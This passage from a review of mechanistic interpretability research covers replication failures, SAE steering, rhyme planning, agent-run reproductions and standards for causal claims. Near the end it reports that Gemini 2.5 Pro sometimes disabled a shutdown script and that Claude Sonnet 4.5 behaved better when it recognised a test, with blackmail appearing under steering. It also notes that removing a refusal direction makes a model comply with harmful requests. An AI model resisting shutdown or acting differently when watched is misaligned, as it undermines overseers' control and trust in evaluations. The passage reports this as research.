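| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

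Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues call both effects statistically significant and larger than the effect of random neurons. But their significance test compares switching off the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with switching off random neurons. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.4 points, only 1.0 point less than the selected neurons did. On BioASQ, it *raised* accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the selected neurons lowered it. Without knowing how much the result varies from one random set to another, we can't tell whether the selected neurons are unusual.

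The BioASQ p-value of 0.026 is also doubtful. A fall of 0.9 points is about five questions in 500. Even if all five answers changed from right to wrong and no others changed, an exact test would give p = 0.06. The published value must come from pooling the five seeds or from an approximation that is inaccurate for so few changes. Pooling would make the p-value too small if the seeds reused the same questions.

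The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons cause hallucination, switching them off should lead to fewer false answers, yet accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell when Cavus and colleagues doubled the neurons' activity, which looks more like general damage. One possible defence is that the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that stopped guessing would also score lower. Counting refusals separately would settle this. Cavus and colleagues agree that the next step is to test unrelated abilities.

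An earlier dispute of this kind concerned "knowledge neurons", which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 store a model's individual facts. As Cavus and colleagues note, Niu and colleagues later questioned whether changing these neurons acts on stored knowledge rather than through something more diffuse.

### Steering features in Llama 3.1

In Anthropic's best-known work on SAEs, Templeton and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and used them to steer the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to get similar results from Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs.

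Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results in Llama. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Llama continued "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita" without steering, and with "coffee" when they increased the feature. Reducing the feature removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink. Features in the middle layers worked best, as Anthropic had expected.

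Other features did not match their labels. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", so it was active on "coffin" too. Reducing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket". The feature has a consistent causal effect, and only its label is wrong. Another feature, supposedly for climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Labels also failed to distinguish features. Layer 18 had five features for coffee, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, but the features did not respond most strongly to the terms chosen for them. Some overlap is normal, because large SAEs often split a concept into finer ones. In Anthropic's work, one San Francisco feature became two in an SAE four times as large and eleven in the largest. But the labels on Llama's five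 coffee features did little to show what each one added.

The effect of steering depended on its strength. With a coefficient of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it took a coefficient of 2 to produce tennis. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, hot tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8.

Differences in the set-up could explain part of this. The open SAEs had 32,768 features per layer, about a thousandth as many as Anthropic's largest, so they may have merged concepts that a larger SAE would separate. Another language model wrote the labels, and some failures may come from a bad label on a coherent feature. The coefficients may also not be comparable. In Templeton's method, a strength of 5 sets a feature to five times its maximum activation. Ronge and colleagues multiplied each feature's direction by the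 coefficient, without adjusting for the feature's usual range. A coefficient of 5 would then be small for a feature whose activation often reaches 50 and extreme for one whose activation rarely passes 2.

Each example was also a single reply, because every run used the same seed. The change from baseball to soccer could therefore have been chance. Generating twenty replies at each strength, with a few random features as controls, would show whether the change was due to chance.

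Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to find weaknesses, and they say they lacked the resources for a representative survey. The examples are enough to show that nobody should rely on a feature's label without testing it, especially where safety is at stake, but they don't show how many features fail in Llama or Claude.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme before it writes the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the newline between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

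Jacopin tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Like the original, the study used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but have features that can write to several later layers. It covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Jacopin split the claim into three parts.

| Part of the claim | Result in the open models |
|---|---|
| Steering works at only one position | Returned in all seven settings |
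| That position is the newline | Not found: it was the last token of the prompt in six settings and the one before it in the seventh |
| Features for the coming rhyme are active at the newline | Not found: they were no more common there than elsewhere |

The prompts for this test stopped just before the rhyming word, so the position where steering worked was right next to the word the model had to produce. Steering there can make the model produce a word without involving any plan. Random features also had their largest effects at that position, though these were much smaller. The added word became likely enough to change the text in only two settings, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. A plot of effect against position would have a single peak, like Anthropic's, but in a different place and for a different reason.

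Stopping before the last word also left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline, steered there and let the model write the whole line. In one Gemma setting, the added word, "around", became the first word of 703 lines out of 720. Lines ending in the new rhyme rose only from 21 to 38. Excluding lines where "around" had already appeared before the last word, the count fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin thought of this exclusion after seeing the data, but it shows a problem for any steering experiment in which the added word can itself count as a success.

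Several differences from the original study could explain the failure. Jacopin estimates that the open models are a hundredth to a thousandth the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen reported that planning in the Qwen3 models becomes stronger with size, so the smaller models may not plan. The open transcoders also had far fewer features than Anthropic's 30 million.

The two studies also found features in different ways. Lindsey's team worked backwards from a particular completion to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin had no tool for this and looked for features whose output direction pointed towards rhyming words, which favours features that make the model say a word immediately. The features that Jacopin meant to suppress were inactive at the position where steering worked. Lindsey's team also didn't report steering strengths, and the best strength in the open models ranged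 from 1 to 25.

To avoid relying on transcoders, Jacopin used activation patching on Gemma 2 2B. The poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line, where the rhyme differed. Jacopin copied the newline's activations at every layer from one poem into the other and let the model write the fourth line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.12). The activations at the newline differed between the poems, so they held information about the rhyme that the model didn't use there.

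This makes poor transcoders an unlikely explanation for the null result at Gemma's newline, and leaves the model's size or training as the main candidates. The null result doesn't show that Gemma never plans, because after the patch the model could still attend to the unchanged last word of the third line, and it might form a plan from that word or later in the line. Jacopin notes that the result doesn't count against the original claim about Claude either. The next step would be to run the same patching test on larger open models and look for the size at which the newline begins to matter.

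### Reruns by AI agents

Repeats like these take weeks of skilled work, which is one reason they are rare. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read an interpretability study, run its code, try to reproduce the results and test them on new models or data. They tried it on 30 studies, 20 produced by AI agents and ten written by people. Half of the AI-produced studies were replications of known results.

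More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of missing packages or code that did not run. Some had subtler problems. For example, in one agent-written study, a correlation was 0.66 in the report and 0.72 in the rerun. The code had calculated the correlation on only a subset of the examples, which the report did not explain.

People using the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agents from running code, agreement fell to about 45%. The agents caught 67 of the 87 failures that people found (77%) and reported 51 that people had missed. The agents are more thorough than the human judges if all 51 are real, but 43% of the agents' reports are false alarms if none are.

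The published evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The human judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one judged each study, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. The authors also rated the quality of the agents' evaluations, at over 4.7 out of 5. The agents ran each check three times and recorded a failure if any run failed, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. A 5% chance of failing a sound study in one run becomes 14% over three independent runs.

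*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that proposes hypotheses about models and tests them. To measure how reliably it carries out experiments, Wang's team had it reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and another AI model, Claude Opus 5, scored the results, and Mechanist did better than both Claude Code, a general coding agent, and an earlier AI research system. The sample is small, and the scores measure how well the system runs experiments, so they don't show how many published findings are true.

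Mechanist also produces new claims that need replicating. In Pythia-1B, it identified an attention head that helps the model report what someone else believes. Switching off the head lowered accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%, but the model still answered 71% of questions about the facts themselves correctly. One of Mechanist's agents checks whether a result survives a change of method, data or model, and Wang and colleagues report results for OLMo models too. But in the published case studies, the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, proposed the hypothesis, ran the experiment and verified the result. GPT-5.4 also reviewed the work, but Claude had already designed most of it.

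MechEvalAgent has a related weakness, because Bai and colleagues used the same software, Scribe, for the agents that did the research and the agents that evaluated it. If both misread a library's documentation in the same way, the rerun will wrongly confirm the result. An evaluating agent may also know the expected result because the published paper was in its training data. To reduce this risk, Bai and colleagues hide the report from the agent while it reruns the experiment, but the agent may still remember a famous result.

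As in staged screening, a second test is less useful when it shares the first test's mistakes. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a claim. Two runs will both be wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 5% of the time if half of each run's errors come from a shared cause. A third or fourth run by the same agent would barely lower that 5%.

A team could make the repeat more independent by giving an agent from another developer the method, without the code or results, and having it write its own program and prompts. This is closer to what a new team does, and it would also show whether the published description is complete enough to follow. If the result differed, a person would have to work out whether the original, the rerun or the description was at fault.

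## How much evidence does a causal claim need?

A result can replicate every time and still not support the claim made about it. Suppose five teams all find that lowering the activation of the neuron in layer 20 reduces validation. One team writes that the neuron "affects" validation, and a second writes that it is "the mechanism" for it. The second team has made a much stronger claim from the same evidence, and researchers disagree about what it should have to show before making that claim.

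### Stating what the claim depends on

Economists who claim that a training scheme raised wages have to explain why their comparison is fair. They might assume, for example, that the people who joined would otherwise have earned as much as those who didn't, and critics can then attack that assumption directly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before a measured effect supports the causal claim. For a circuit found by activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

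- The circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour.
- The patch does not open a dormant route.
- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

A large patching effect tests neither of the first two, because the model may have other routes and the effect itself may come from a dormant one. Lin and Liu therefore ask anyone who makes a causal claim to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
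2. Name the strategy that is meant to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test or stress at least one core assumption, and say what finding would count against the others.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Joshi and colleagues ask for a more specific claim, one that names the quantity being estimated (the estimand), the class of interventions it covers, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart, which they call an equivalence class. For the neuron, the interventions might be setting it to any value between 6 and 9, and the equivalence class might contain "stores distress" and "stores the decision to validate". They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can't be distinguished by looking at them or weighing them but can be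 with a magnet.

Joshi and colleagues allow the class to contain more than one explanation, because the amount of ambiguity that is acceptable can depend on the use. A classifier works equally well if the recovered features are linear mixtures of the true ones. Steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a single fact needs the individual elements.

### Two audits of published claims

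Both teams checked how far existing papers fall short.

| | Lin and Liu, first audit | Lin and Liu, second audit | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10 papers, chosen by hand | 30 papers | 50 papers, 186 claims |
| Text used | Abstract and main text | Title, abstract and publication details | Full text |
| Coders | One person | Two people | Claude Opus 4.5, then seven language models |
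| Main result | No section on identification assumptions | No section on identification assumptions | Wording stronger than the method in 53.5% of claims |

None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section on assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions informally and four stated none. Even if the ten had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with up to 31% of papers having such a section. The second audit adds almost nothing, because a coder who sees only the abstract can't find a section in the main text.

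The second audit is more informative about how authors present their claims. Lin and Liu counted how many of 30 papers offered a performance measure as causal support without stating what the causal reading assumes. They found 19 when they resolved coders' disagreements in the authors' favour and 26 when they resolved them the other way. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

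Joshi and colleagues placed each method on a rung of Pearl's ladder, did the same for the wording of each claim, and recorded a gap when the wording was higher. They counted "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 41.1% were one rung too high and 12.4% were two rungs too high. The total fell from 53.5% to 47.0% when they left out gaps that came only from conventional phrases.

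Seven models then rated the same claims, and all seven agreed on which rung the wording belonged to for only 34.4% of them. The share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original session, where it had search tools and human oversight. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers and left 84% unchanged, but agreement among models may still reflect shared tendencies.

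The definition of a gap is also inconsistent. The coding rules put "encodes" on the highest rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" therefore has no gap under the checklist but the largest possible gap under the coding rules. Joshi and colleagues say that the rate measures how readers could misread claims, not whether the findings are wrong, and several groups had replicated one paper with inflated wording.

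They also coded each claim's replication status, using citations, code repositories and forum posts, but published no totals. Their code includes an analysis comparing replication with the gaps, but it is switched off. So we still don't know whether papers with stronger wording replicate less often. If they do, that would be the best reason to set stricter standards for wording.

### Judging an explanation by what it can do

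Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by its usefulness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations. In the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues say they learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data. The classifiers mostly didn't, and the team gave SAEs a lower priority.

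The team now tests its ideas on proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a goal it can't study directly. A proxy task can test understanding as well as control. For example, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. After reading the model's written reasoning, researchers suspected that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. They tested this causal explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They did not examine any activations.

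This is a strong argument against measuring only what is convenient for interpretability researchers. It also sets a standard that outsiders can check, since "this vector increases blackmail" is easier to test than "this feature is causally meaningful". But researchers may learn to pass the proxy task instead of solving the problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only if it writes "I should lie now". *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the pragmatic approach, calls this the approach's main risk.

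### Choosing what to measure

All of these proposals face a more basic objection. Researchers have to decide what counts as validation before they can estimate a neuron's effect on it, and they can't use a statistical method to make that decision. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a similar point in 2016 about whether obesity causes death. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change, because dieting, surgery and illness could affect survival differently.

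Suppose the first researcher lowers the neuron from 9 to 6 and scores the same replies under two definitions.

| Definition of validation | Neuron at 9 | Neuron at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The reply says that the user's feelings are valid or understandable | 80% | 35% |
| The reply expresses any sympathy | 96% | 94% |

The neuron has a large effect on validation under the narrow definition but little under the broad one, because the model writes "I'm so sorry about your father" instead, which the broad definition also counts as validation. Testing more messages would make all four figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which row answers the company's question.

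Editing a model's inputs raises the same problem. To measure the effect of distress in a message, an experimenter might ask a language model to rewrite each message in a neutral tone, but the rewriting could also change its length or grammar. In a study of models that score replies, Reber and colleagues (2025) rewrote each text twice, so that both versions they compared would contain the unintended changes that rewriting tends to introduce.

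People who hold this view still see value in causal claims, but they want researchers to define each variable in plain language, have people check a sample of the labels, and publish the labelling procedure as well as the code. That seems right, but calling the results arbitrary would go too far. Once the company has chosen the narrow definition, the fall of 45 percentage points is a fact about the model. Evidence can also inform the choice of definition. If users complain about the stock phrase and not about sympathy, the narrow definition is the useful one.

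### When success carries over to new inputs

The pragmatists and Joshi's team disagree most directly about whether success on a task can replace identification. Joshi's team argues that a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the pragmatists themselves use as an example, supports this. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8%. But Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, told Google DeepMind that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without making it blackmail more. Vectors that pass the obvious proxy task of stopping those mentions can therefore differ in their effect on blackmail. Choosing the vector that produces the most blackmail wouldn't solve the problem, because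 the resulting rate would no longer be a fair measure of misalignment.

A success can also fail to carry over because the mix of inputs changes. In the earlier example, lowering the neuron reduced validation by 50 points on messages about bereavement and raised it by 30 on messages about work. With 70% of messages about bereavement, the average effect was −26 points. If the company launches the model in offices, where only 20% are about bereavement, the prediction is

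0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 30 = +14 points

The intervention that reduced validation in the test would now increase it. This calculation is a simple case of what causal theorists call transport. It works if the effect within each group stays the same and the test covered every group that appears in the new setting. A user who is angry about a refund belongs to neither group, so the test doesn't support any prediction about them.

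Joshi and colleagues say that this kind of reasoning makes failures such as those of the SAE classifiers predictable, but so far they have only explained such failures afterwards. They list predicting which edits will generalise as an open research question, so Google DeepMind's practice of testing on unfamiliar data remains the more proven safeguard. The two approaches work well together, because testers can use a list of explanations that the evidence can't separate to choose which new inputs to try.

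### Would disclosure have prevented the known errors?

Lin and Liu attribute several errors that were later corrected to a failure to disclose assumptions. The argument is convincing for SAEs. Anyone who had to write "these features are the model's own units, and another SAE would find them too" would see that they could test this by training another SAE. Leask and colleagues did so in 2025 with SAEs of different sizes and found that about a third of the features in the larger one were missing from the smaller one. The assumption that causal tracing finds the best layer to edit was just as easy to state and test.

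It is less convincing for dormant routes. Lin and Liu complain that the team that mapped the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small never engaged with this problem, but Makelov and colleagues described it about a year after the circuit was mapped, and researchers can disclose only the assumptions they think of. In the second audit, only 2 of 7 patching papers substituted a performance measure for identification, compared with all 6 SAE papers. The samples are tiny, but this suggests that a published warning helps.

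Preregistration and proper controls address many of the errors described in earlier sections, such as measuring a feature on the data used to select it, or comparing ablated neurons with an unchanged model instead of with random neurons. A numbered list of assumptions would not have prevented these errors, because they had nothing to do with identification. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that authors could fill the new section with boilerplate. No paper they read had such a section, so nobody can yet compare papers that disclose their assumptions with papers that don't. The proposal is still worth adopting, because writing down assumptions takes little effort and gives other teams something specific to challenge.

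### Matching the wording to the evidence

The company's claims could use any of four wordings, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

| Wording | What it requires for the neuron | What it requires for the 3,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| "Predicts validation" | On new messages, its activation forecasts validating replies better than simple cues such as message length | Among models trained on different mixtures, those with more of the dialogues validate more |
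| "Changes validation when altered" | Moving it within its normal range changes validation more than moving matched neurons does, and other abilities survive | Retraining with and without the dialogues, over several seeds, gives a larger difference than removing random data |
| "Is needed for validation" | Without it, validation disappears from the individual replies that had it, under several replacement values | Without them, validation does not develop from the remaining data |
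| "Is the mechanism" or "is the source" | Tests establish what it computes, what feeds it and what reads it, and rule out named rivals | Adding them to data that lack the behaviour produces it, removing them prevents it, and the starting model did not already have it |

Silencing a component suddenly can make it look more necessary than it is. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. They say this is because sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Ablating the neuron could likewise stop validation by disrupting later layers, which is one reason to try several replacement values for its activation.

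Calling something the mechanism also requires evidence about how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain area, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the movement was due. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other, which testing one side alone could not have shown. The equivalent test for the neuron is to ablate it and its suspected backups, separately and together, and to measure the later components as well as the reply.

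### How the use changes the standard

A claim that is too weak for one purpose can be good enough for another. If acting on a true claim gains G and acting on a false one loses L, then acting is worthwhile when the probability that the claim is true is above

L / (G + L)

Suppose that following up a lead wastes one day if the lead is false and saves 19 days if it is true. Following it up is worthwhile on average if the lead has more than a 1/20, or 5%, chance of being true, so evidence that a feature predicts the behaviour may be enough for a hypothesis. The threshold is 50% for a product change whose possible gain and loss are equal, and 99.9% for an assurance of safety that would do 999 times as much harm if false as good if true.

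The kind of evidence needed changes too. A developer who wants fewer validating replies needs to know how the proposed change affects real conversations, including its side effects. She doesn't need to know whether the neuron represents distress or the decision to validate, as long as she keeps measuring its effects after release and can reverse the change.

An assurance has to cover conversations that nobody has tested. Suppose the company wants to promise that, with the neuron held low, the model will never tell a user in crisis that a dangerous plan is valid. If 3,000 test conversations produce no such reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 replies in every million conversations. That limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. To extend the promise to other conversations, the company would need evidence that no other component can produce the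 reply, even when a user tries to provoke it.

It takes less evidence to raise a concern about a model than to rule one out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 originally scored zero for misbehaviour, but it misbehaved about 8% of the time under steering meant to remove its awareness of being tested. The original score was then no longer reassuring, even if damage from the steering caused some of the misbehaviour. If the rate had stayed at zero, Anthropic would have needed to show that the steering had removed the model's awareness of the test and not just its habit of mentioning it.
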